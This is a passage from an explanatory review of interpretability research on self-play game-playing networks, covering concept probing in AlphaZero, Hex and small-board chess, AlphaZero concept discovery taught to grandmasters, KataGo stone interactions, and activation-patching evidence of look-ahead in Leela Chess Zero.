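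Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, reached similar conclusions by watching games between copies of the network from 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps. He did this before seeing the other results. The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 games, which Kramnik attributed to a much better sense of the pieces' value. The 64,000-step version won 79 of 100 games against the 32,000-step version, and Kramnik thought this was mainly because it understood king safety better. By 128,000 steps, the program could accept sacrificed material and survive the attack that followed, because it was better at assessing which attacks would work.

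A strong player could describe the network's progress in ordinary chess language. People also teach chess in roughly this order, starting with the value of the pieces. But comparing the value of each side's pieces is also the easiest way to predict who will win, so any learner that improves by predicting results would tend to pick it up early. The order may reflect the game more than any similarity between AlphaZero and human students.

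### AlphaZero didn't repeat the history of human openings

McGrath and colleagues compared how opening play developed in AlphaZero and in people. The two might have developed alike if human concepts were the only route to strong chess. The comparison used entropy, a measure of how widely choices are spread. White has 20 possible first moves, so the entropy of a player's first move ranges from 0, if the player always makes the same move, to log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, if the player picks evenly among all 20.

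The entropy of AlphaZero's first move fell from 4.32 bits to an average of 2.86 after a million training steps, equivalent to choosing evenly among about seven moves. Among human players, it rose instead. It was only 0.33 bits in recorded games from 1400 to 1800, when nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn two squares, and had reached 1.87 bits at the top level by the end of the twentieth century, equivalent to between three and four moves.

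The comparison is imperfect because the human records cover thousands of fairly expert players and leave out most beginners, whereas AlphaZero starts out playing as a complete beginner. Its training also adds randomness to encourage exploration. McGrath and colleagues say the reason for the difference is unclear.

AlphaZero did come to favour many of the openings that people play, moving from near-random choices to familiar ones between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. It initially gave four standard replies to the king's-pawn opening a combined probability of 20%, the same as their share of the 20 legal replies. That rose to 80% in this period. The change came soon after material began to affect the network's forecast of the game's outcome, and while mobility was becoming more important to that forecast. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network could recognise good openings once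 it had the right concepts, although the timing alone can't show that learning the concepts caused the change in openings.

### Much of the network remains unexplained

All the evidence so far comes from looking for concepts that people had already named. Stockfish's programmers chose theirs to help an engine win, so the same concepts are useful to a network trained by self-play. Few of them would help to predict human players without also helping to beat them. Finding these concepts in AlphaZero is strong evidence that a network can learn them without human data, but they are more likely to be found there than human chess ideas in general.

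Studying AlphaZero through human concepts also leaves out whatever it represents that people have no name for. The later study *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), which looked for concepts that people lack, calls this approach "a bias that limits what we can discover".

McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt to search for concepts without labels, using non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds the activations by adding together a limited set of patterns. Because the patterns can't cancel one another, each one often looks like a separate part of the whole. The researchers inspected the positions and squares where each pattern was strong. They could interpret several patterns in chess terms but left most of those in the later layers unexplained.

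The probes gave a matching result, with scores for most human concepts levelling off or falling about halfway through the network. The later blocks may be using those concepts to select a move, or computing things that were not on the list. McGrath and colleagues accept that understanding these layers will require new ways to discover concepts. Their evidence for human concepts therefore mostly concerns the first half of AlphaZero's network.

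Self-play isn't necessarily the reason for the unexplained half. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found a similar decline in a grandmaster-level chess network that had not learned by self-play. Probes in its early layers recognised concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In its deeper layers, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%, when guessing would score 50%. The figures can't be used to rank the two networks, because the networks differ in design as well as training and the studies used different concepts. But they do show that later layers can become hard to interpret even without self-play.

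### Does the network use what it represents?

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs find correlations, not causes. Even the formula that predicts AlphaZero's forecast from piece counts shows only that the forecast correlates with them, not how the network computes the forecast.

Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, measured how well probe scores reflect a concept's importance. They trained the neural network that newer versions of Stockfish use to evaluate positions on data generated by Leela. They then trained further copies, each time removing every position that contained one chosen concept, such as only one side having the bishop pair. Each copy played 9,000 games against the normal network, and they used the loss in playing strength to measure how much the missing concept mattered.

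Removing positions where only one side had a queen lowered the network's Elo rating by 31.6 points. Removing positions with the bishop pair lowered it by 21.7, and removing those with the equivalent pair of knights lowered it by 10.0. Removing positions with exactly five pawns on dark squares, a concept the researchers invented to be useless, lowered it by a negligible 1.8. Linear probes on the normal network were nearly as accurate for the knight pair as for the bishop pair, though the bishop pair mattered about twice as much. Across all six concepts, the correlation between probe accuracy and importance was 0.69, but this figure is uncertain because there were so few concepts.

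The correlation rose to 0.83 when Pálsson and Björnsson used the difference in probe accuracy between the normal network and the copy trained without the concept. Applying this to AlphaZero would mean retraining it once per concept, which would take an enormous amount of compute. Stockfish's network is also far shallower than AlphaZero's, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, we can't tell from the AlphaZero plots which of the concepts it depends on most.

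### Hex: comparing what an agent represents with what it does

The board game Hex allows a more direct comparison between representation and behaviour. Two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board with an unbroken chain. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-style agent that had learned Hex by self-play on a nine-by-nine board. They chose nine concepts that human players teach to beginners.

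The simplest concept is the bridge, which is two pieces of the same colour with two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. Six other concepts help a player connect or block. The remaining two concern cells to avoid. For instance, a dead cell can't affect the result whoever fills it, so playing there wastes a move.

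For the probes, the researchers generated 2,500 boards per concept, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered at random. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same arbitrary way, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns that matter in Hex. They counted only the accuracy a probe achieved beyond this control.

They then tested whether the agent acted on each concept. For the bridge, they built boards on which the opponent plays in one of its two cells and the agent loses unless it plays in the other. They needed these forced positions because the agent often wins slowly. A win earns the same reward however long it takes, so not completing a chain at once doesn't mean that the agent failed to detect it.

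By the end of training, the agent could use all seven of the helpful concepts to win, and probes could detect them in its network. Probes were less able to detect the concepts for cells to avoid, and the agent still played pointless moves in 25% of the tests. The reward explains this better than a general inability to learn human concepts. A person regards filling a dead cell as a mistake, but an agent that is already winning loses no reward by doing it. In one nearly finished game, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations.

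This fits the argument that the task determines which concepts a network learns, as long as the task is understood to include its scoring rule. Human players may value an idea because it is elegant or easy to prove, but self-play training favors a clear representation of that idea only if it affects the reward.

The Hex study also bears on how much AlphaZero owed to its designers, who built the layout of a chessboard into its convolutions. The Hex network learned the shape of its board from play. It received the board as a plain list of cells, with no indication of which cells touch. Lovering and colleagues compared the weights the network attached to each cell and found that, by the 15th of 20 saved stages, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours.

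A less expected result was that the agent began to pass the behavioural tests about halfway through training, before the probes began to improve. It also passed them with search before the network could pass them alone. The search seems to find a useful reply by trying out moves, and training then builds the concept into the network. A study of the network alone, like the one on AlphaZero, could therefore miss a concept that the whole program already uses.

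These results link representation and use more closely than the chess study did, but Lovering and colleagues didn't alter the network's activations to see whether its moves changed. They also didn't check whether the agent makes mistakes on the boards where the probe fails. Nearly all the tests with a forced reply require the agent to interrupt a chain that the opponent is about to complete. An agent with only that general idea might pass many of them, although the tested agent's results varied somewhat between concepts.

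### The positions came from human games

McGrath and colleagues examined AlphaZero almost entirely on positions from human games, although it never trained on any. Lovering and colleagues note that such games are "off-distribution" for AlphaZero, meaning they differ from the games it learned from. They add that their own artificial Hex boards may not occur in self-play either.

Human games and self-play games can diverge quickly. With about 25 legal moves per turn, the next six moves, counting both players' moves, can be played in 25⁶, or around 244 million, ways. One AlphaZero training run gave the Berlin defence a probability of only 5.5%, although the opening had by then become highly fashionable among grandmasters. That network would seldom have played through positions that are common in human games, and would have played many games through positions that are rare or absent in them.

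Using positions from human games could distort the probe scores in either direction. Scores may be too low if the network represents a concept less clearly in positions that hardly ever occur in its own games. They may be too high if a probe relies on patterns common in human games. For example, a safe king in human games has usually castled, so a probe for king safety might succeed by detecting castled kings, then fail in self-play games where the king is safe in the centre. A high score on human positions would then be weak evidence of how the network represents king safety in its own games.

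Chess networks can depend on familiar positions. The network that Lomasov and colleagues probed plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces but keeps the same rules of movement and most of the same concepts.

Researchers have no archive of human games for small boards. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) used self-play to train one agent on a four-by-five board and another on a six-by-six board. The first played 25,000 training games and the second 200,000, compared with an estimated 44 million for AlphaZero. The researchers collected positions for their probes by making saved versions of the agents play one another, with some random moves mixed in for variety. They used 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative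 examples for each concept.

Of the four concepts tested, the agent on the smaller board first came to represent whether it had a material advantage. It represented threats to the opponent's queen after about 30 rounds of training, and threats of checkmate after about 50. The larger agent represented the same three concepts by the end of training. Probes could already partly detect material advantage and threats of checkmate in its network before training, which shows why probe scores need to be compared with those from an untrained network. The probes scored about zero on random labels.

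So some human concepts can also be read from self-play networks in self-play positions. This weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it, because these four concepts are less likely than king safety or space to change meaning between human and machine games. Three of them follow almost directly from the rules of chess, and the fourth, material, is simple to count. Researchers could settle the question for AlphaZero by fitting probes on human positions and testing them on positions from its own games. If the probes scored about as well on those positions for the subtler concepts, the network would be representing them in much the same way in both kinds of position.

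Hammersborg and Strümke argue that self-play may even help, because an agent that explores will meet positions that experts consider unlikely. This could lead it to learn more general concepts than it would from a curated collection. They didn't train an imitation network for comparison, so this remains a suggestion.

Their fourth concept was whether the player to move is in check, one of the most basic ideas in chess because it limits which moves are legal. The six-by-six agent learned to represent it. The four-by-five agent represented it only weakly throughout training, even though it drew almost all its games, the correct result with best play on that board. Hammersborg and Strümke suspect this is because so few of the possible moves are legal on such a small board. The agent may also encode check in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The two networks differed in size and design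 as well as board, so comparing them can't isolate the reason.

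## What do self-play networks know that people do not, and can people learn it?

A probe for known human concepts can't find an idea that people have never had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for such ideas and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, gives a famous example of knowledge that only a machine had. In AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move surprised both Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo first learned from human games, so a system trained partly on human data can also find something that people don't know.

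### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The team first looked for signs that AlphaZero had any such knowledge. They ran 17,184 positions from its games and as many from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, then counted the independent directions in the activations for each set, a number called the rank. If two features always rise and fall together in human games, they vary along only one direction. If one sometimes rises without the other in AlphaZero's games, they vary along two, and the rank is one higher.

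At layer 19, the last in the main body of the network, AlphaZero's games had a rank of 8,269 and the human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. At layer 23, which helps to choose the move, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. In the raw input, the ranks were nearly equal (728 for AlphaZero's games, 730 for human ones), so by this measure AlphaZero's positions were no more varied than the human ones.

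The result shows that AlphaZero's own games put its network into states that grandmasters' games don't, but those states need not contain useful knowledge. Very bad games might also produce extra directions, and the comparison included no third set of games to rule this out. The network also trained only on its own games, so it may represent that kind of position in finer detail. Game records also don't capture everything people know, since a grandmaster may understand a plan that hardly ever comes up. Schut and colleagues treat the ranks as a hint that new concepts may exist, and used them to choose layers 19 and 23 for the search.

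### From a preferred line of play to a concept

To avoid elementary ideas, the team compared two versions of AlphaZero from late in training and kept positions where they preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker one.

AlphaZero's search compares many possible continuations of a position and settles on one. Schut and colleagues reasoned that if it clearly prefers one line to another, some concept should explain why. They looked for a direction *v* in the activations that is more strongly present along the preferred line than along a rejected one:

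minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the network's activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, *z*ₜ⁻ is the same for the rejected line, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*. Keeping this sum small drives most of those numbers to zero. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so in practice the left side has to exceed the right by some margin.

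For example, a network might have only three activations, and the method might require a margin of 1. After one move, the activations in the preferred line differ from those in the rejected line by (2, 0, −1), and after two moves by (1, 0.5, 0.5). The smallest solution is *v* = (1, 0, 0), which separates the lines by 2 after one move and by 1 after two. The method therefore uses only the first activation to distinguish the two lines.

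For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The team threw out pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branch off from the preferred one a few moves later, so that the same direction had to account for several decisions.

Even so, layer 19 has 16,384 activations, and one position supplies far fewer inequalities than that, so many directions will satisfy them, including some that don't represent any concept. Finding a direction is therefore very weak evidence of a concept, and most of the work is deciding which directions to keep.

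### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

For each candidate, the team collected other positions where the same direction separated the preferred line from a rejected one. They then tested whether a weaker network could learn from these examples. The student was an earlier saved version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. The team trained it on some of the examples to match the finished network's move probabilities, then tested it on the rest.

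After 50 passes through a small set of concept examples, a student did as well on unseen examples as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But the students taught with concept examples also did better on random test positions, so part of the benefit came from the examples being good chess lessons in general. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

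The second filter tested for novelty. The team computed one set of basic directions from the activations for human games and another from those for AlphaZero's games. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the first *k* directions of each set:

novelty = (error with human directions) − (error with AlphaZero's directions)

If the human set leaves a squared error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's set leaves 0.25, the novelty score is 0.05. A concept passed if its score was positive for every value of *k* the team tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

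"Novel" here means only that AlphaZero's games describe the concept somewhat better than human games do. In the example, both sets of games describe most of the concept. The candidate concepts also came from AlphaZero's games, which should give AlphaZero's directions an advantage. The filter can't show that no player has had the idea, and the team accept that almost any new chess idea will resemble older, more general ones.

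### Teaching the grandmasters

The preprint names the four participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held a world title in some form of chess. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they tried four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts in words.

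An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

The published table lists the fourth player's gain as 6%, but the fractions in the table give a gain of 9 percentage points. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The scores are anonymous in the journal version to protect the players' privacy.

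One of the concepts illustrates the difficulty they faced. In its first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that brings out a piece and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop two squares further, to g5. Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The detour helps White, although it seems to gain nothing, because Black will soon castle behind that pawn, and the pawn's advance leaves the king more exposed.

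A few moves later, AlphaZero, playing White, lets Black take its queen for a knight and a bishop, giving up nine points for six by the usual count. Players normally sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain, such as checkmate, but here White just continues bringing out pieces. White is better because Black's pawn is on h6, and would be lost if the pawn were still on its original square.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to give up a pawn right in front of its own king. The grandmaster also missed this, and later called the queen move "useful" but the pawn advance "not natural". The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero of four puzzles to two of four.

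Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. That could describe much of good chess, and they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common. They also graphed how the concept relates to known ones and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. A grandmaster could apply the concept in new positions even though no one had yet been able to define it.

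### How much did the players learn?

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The published standard error, which estimates how much that average would vary by chance, is 0.12, but this looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses averaging 0.85 imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with the larger error, a gain of this size would be unlikely to come from chance alone. The study had only four players, though, and the team call it a proof of concept.

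The cause of the improvement is less certain because the study had no comparison group. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player might start looking for surprising moves in general. The team raise this possibility but think it affects elite players less, since they already look for such moves. Players may also have improved with practice, or the puzzles in the third phase may have been easier by chance, since the team assigned puzzles to phases at random and used only four per concept in each phase. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's play closely as a co-author with McGrath and colleagues.

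The team had a suitable control for the student networks, some of which it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It could have run a similar control in the human study by giving other grandmasters the same number of AlphaZero's solutions, chosen without concept directions. If those players had improved just as much, searching the network for concepts would have added nothing to what people can learn from AlphaZero's moves.

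People do learn from such moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Marc Lanctot, a member of the AlphaGo team, who was delighted that human Go players had improved thanks to creative moves by superhuman programs. Researchers have studied this kind of learning for several years. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) cites separate studies of professional Go players' performance, novelty in human decisions, and training with chess computers. Players can learn this way while the network remains a black box, so improvement after contact with an AI system is weak evidence that the system is interpretable.

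Players scored higher by matching AlphaZero's moves more often, which shows that they had learned to predict AlphaZero but may or may not mean that they would play better against people. AlphaZero's plan in the queen sacrifice depends on accurate play for many moves afterwards, so a person who copied the first move but could not follow it up might do worse than with the ordinary bishop move.

### Looking for plans in Leela and patterns in Go

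*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) adapted the comparison of preferred and rejected lines to Leela. Schut and colleagues solved a separate problem for each concept, whereas Poupart trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find many features at once. For each pair of lines, the SAE received the activations for the starting position and for a later position in one of the lines.

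Poupart divided the features into two groups. The common features, *c*, should describe what both lines inherit from the starting position, and the differentiating features, *d*, should describe what sets them apart. An extra penalty during training encouraged this division:

‖*c*⁺ − *c*⁻‖₁ + ‖*d*⁺ ⊙ *d*⁻‖₁

The plus and minus signs mark the preferred and rejected lines, and ⊙ multiplies each feature's strengths in the two lines. A common feature with strength 3 in one line and 2 in the other adds 1 to the penalty. A differentiating feature with those strengths adds 6, while one that is active in only one line adds nothing.

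The division only partly worked. A probe trained to tell preferred lines from rejected ones using the differentiating features had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.566. The common features, which should have been of little use for this, scored 0.537, and both groups together scored 0.578. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds of line were equally frequent. Many of the common features were almost never active, and others seemed to have memorised particular lines.

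Poupart also presents two hand-picked features. One seems to respond to the safety of pieces, including squares where a king could shelter, and the other to threats by rooks. Any club player knows both ideas. The study shows that a search without labels can find recognisable chess ideas in a self-play network, but it didn't find one that people lack, and no players tested the features.

Researchers have tried something similar in Go. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, studied KataGo, a strong open-source program that learned by self-play. They measured how much a group of stones matters beyond the contributions of its parts. For two stones *a* and *b*, this is

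*I*(*a*, *b*) = *v*(*a*, *b*) − *v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*) + *v*(neither)

where *v* is White's advantage, according to the network, when only those stones remain from the group under study. If the four values are 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0, the pair has an effect of 0.4 that neither stone has alone. The same rule extends to larger groups. For ten stones there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, and the team found that 80–85% of them had almost no effect.

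That still left well over a hundred combinations for ten stones, and most of the important ones involved many stones. A pattern of eight stones will seldom recur in another game, so a player can't learn much from it. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for smaller groups that were part of several patterns, and asked professional players to compare the network's assessments with their own. Many of the network's assessments agreed with the usual human understanding, and a few conflicted with it.

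The team see the conflicts as new insights into Go. They may be right, but their method removes stones from the board, creating positions that would not occur in a real game. The network's estimates were biased when one side had far more stones than the other, and the team had to correct for this. Without a test in actual play, it is unclear whether KataGo or a professional is wrong when they disagree.

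### Unknown to people, or beyond their grasp?

A concept may be unknown to people only because nobody has thought of it yet, or it may be one that people couldn't learn even with good teaching and plenty of time. Olah's conjecture that concepts become alien above human level is troubling mainly if it means that people couldn't learn them. Concepts that people just haven't thought of yet may be only a temporary obstacle to interpretability.

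The 2023 preprint concluded that AlphaZero's knowledge may go beyond what people know but is "not beyond human grasp". The summary of the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, is more cautious. It calls the human study preliminary and places the concepts "at the frontier of human understanding". The study tested only a small selection of what the network might contain.

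That selection made success more likely, because the first filter kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. The grandmasters' results can therefore show that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas are learnable, but not that all or most of them are. The method was also limited to linear directions and to explaining each plan by a single concept, so it could have missed ideas that depend on several concepts at once.

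The 97.6% of candidates that the filter removed also does not measure how much people are unable to learn. Many of those candidates may have been concepts people already knew, or directions that fitted only one position. The student was also a network with the same design as its teacher, so what it can learn may differ from what people can. The filter may therefore have discarded some concepts that a grandmaster could understand and kept some that no human player could.

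The players' failure to improve on five concepts doesn't settle whether people can learn them, because the players may have needed more than four examples and more time. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero in each puzzle to find out why it rejects them. The evidence that a concept is beyond human grasp would be stronger if student networks reliably learned it from examples but many experts could not, even with ample time and different kinds of teaching.

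A middle possibility is that people can use an idea but can't explain it. Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the AlphaZero study, deliberately used puzzles instead of verbal explanations. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*, Kim has turned her interpretability research towards passing on at least some of a network's knowledge to people. She draws on the educational idea of the "zone of proximal development", which covers what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. The players' comments suggested that they understood some of the reasoning behind AlphaZero's moves, though it is hard to judge how fully.

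This may be enough for a chess player, who only has to find good moves, but scientists have to explain their methods to colleagues. Science also has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle with a solution to compare against. Kim doesn't assume people will be able to learn from complex scientific networks, but she thinks it is worth trying. She wants her children to be able to become experts in something and have the satisfaction of understanding it deeply.

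Newsroom America also reports that Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But Krenn also thinks that new tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Even then, a physicist might follow every piece and still not see why the whole works, much as a grandmaster can follow each move of AlphaZero's queen sacrifice but not say what idea connects it to the next puzzle.

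## Can researchers trace how a self-play network chooses a move?

To trace how a network gets from the concepts it represents to a move, researchers change its activations and see whether the move changes. They have done this mostly with Leela Chess Zero and small agents that solve box-pushing puzzles.

Leela normally looks ahead by running a search program around its network, but the network plays well even without search, reaching a rating above 2600 on Lichess with a single pass per move. The network might choose moves purely by recognising patterns, such as a knight fork that usually wins material, or it might have learned to work out future moves during that pass.

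### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this kind of internal look-ahead in a transformer, the design behind most language models. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, with a separate set of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, 24 attention heads pass information between squares. Each head has a 64-by-64 table of numbers that sets how much information each square takes from every other. The network scores a move using only the final activations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. The team therefore guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares where those moves will happen.

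Like the network that Monroe and colleagues trained for Leela, this one learned by imitating an earlier network's self-play, not people.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because simple patterns might be enough to solve those. They also discarded puzzles that the main network got wrong, because they had no reason to expect it to represent a solution it had missed. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

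For each puzzle, they made a second board that differed by a small change, such as one piece added or removed. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they used activation patching to copy one square's activations at one layer from the altered board to the original, and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move:

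log odds = ln [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

Replacing the activations on the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average at layer 10, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The square where the first move lands and the square that differs between the boards also matter, as expected. Doing the same on the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to 37%. Leela's choice of the knight move therefore depends heavily on what it has stored at h4, the square the rook would reach on the third move.

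That information has to get from h4 to g6 to affect the knight move. When the team patched the attention heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 stood out. Its table has 4,096 entries, and in 29.8% of puzzles the largest was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this entry to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries together had much less effect. In most puzzles, though, zeroing the one entry lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so the network must often have other ways to use the information.

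Other heads seem to work out what a piece would do after a future move. Among the network's 360 heads, the team found 22 whose attention follows knight moves, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could show what the rook would attack from its new square. When the researchers stopped the matching heads from reading that square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Stopping the heads for other pieces had little effect. Such heads are unsurprising, because the developers built into the input a list of the squares that pieces can reach from each square, but their use for pieces that haven't moved yet is more informative.

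Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to identify the third move's landing square. It gives each candidate square *y* a score:

score(*y*) = (*U* *h*_y) · (*V* *h*₁) + *c*

Here *h*_y is the activations on the candidate square, *h*₁ is the activations on the first move's landing square, and *U*, *V* and *c* are fitted. The attention head compares squares in much the same way. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The 92% figure applies to difficult puzzles that Leela solves, so it doesn't measure how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game.

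### How far ahead, and along how many lines?

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested the same network on puzzles with longer solutions, including 2,200 that take seven moves, four by the player and three by the opponent. Probes predicted where the seventh move would land with low accuracy, but better than they did for a network with random weights. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified also carried information back from the fifth and seventh moves.

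That head is fairly specialised. It matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, as in the knight sacrifice, and more when the line ends in checkmate. When the first three moves land on three different squares, patching any single head has little effect. Filtering the puzzles had raised the share with this kind of capture from 47% to 83%. The best-understood part of Leela's look-ahead may therefore be largely a mechanism for sacrifices.

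Jenner and colleagues had followed only the best line of play, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compared it with others. Cruz examined 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which Leela gave roughly equal probability. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. One would expect this if Leela considers where both lines lead.

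Cruz accepts that these methods can't separate true planning from very sophisticated pattern matching. The head responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs in the first three moves or later in the line, which is some evidence for a general procedure. But a network could also have learned many three-move patterns and chained them together.

### Finding the winning move and playing another

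Even a real look-ahead procedure may not decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used a method called the logit lens to see which move Leela would choose after each layer. The method leaves out what the later layers would add and feeds the result straight to the part of the network that selects moves. This produced a playable chess program for every layer, and in a tournament between these programs, the rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 1,082 after the eleventh and 2,268 for the full network.

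In many puzzles, the correct move was the network's first choice at some middle layer but not at the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved, so forgetting is fairly common among hard puzzles. Some of the forgotten solutions were checkmates in two.

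Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these positions to check whether the look-ahead had failed. The future landing squares again had unusually large effects, and probes identified the third move's square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the full network gave the winning move a probability of only 5.8%. Zeroing the single attention entry reduced this to 1.0%, so the look-ahead still raised the probability of the right move, but something else outweighed it.

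In 87.3% of the puzzles, the solution involved giving up material. In 68.3% of cases, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move that neither captured nor gave check. Its separate forecast of the game's outcome was more favorable after the correct move in 97.0% of the puzzles, so it did not replace the solutions because it misjudged the result.

To find out what the late layers were favouring, the researchers measured how each layer's choices would change a chess concept such as king safety:

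preference = Σ π(*m*) [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(before *m*)]

where π(*m*) is the probability the layer gives to move *m* and *c* is Stockfish's score for the concept. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to a move that reduces it by 30. Its preference is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5, a slight lean towards safety. Early and middle layers leaned towards threatening the opponent, while the late layers shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

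Sandmann and colleagues then changed the network's activations at layer 13 so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this steering, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the best setting solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. They conclude that learned "safety priors" override the look-ahead. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because the same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Bold moves are usually correct in puzzles, so the steering may partly work by making the network favor bold moves in general, as well as by removing an obstacle to solutions it had already found.

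The researchers ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training data, and it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. The training target therefore wasn't to blame, because the network would have learned to play the solution if these positions had come up in training. Caution probably works well in most of Leela's training games, and the network carried it over to positions where caution fails. A network can therefore develop a preference for safe play without any human players to copy.

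This limits what anyone can conclude from finding an algorithm inside a network. Someone who had located Leela's look-ahead, shown that it affects the output and read the winning move from it would still have predicted the wrong move in thousands of puzzles. To predict the output, they would also need to know what else influences it and which influence is stronger. A wrong answer also doesn't show that the network couldn't find the right one. This problem isn't limited to self-play, since Maia-2, which learned from human games, also retained enough information to play well at settings where it blundered.

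### Breaking a whole network into features

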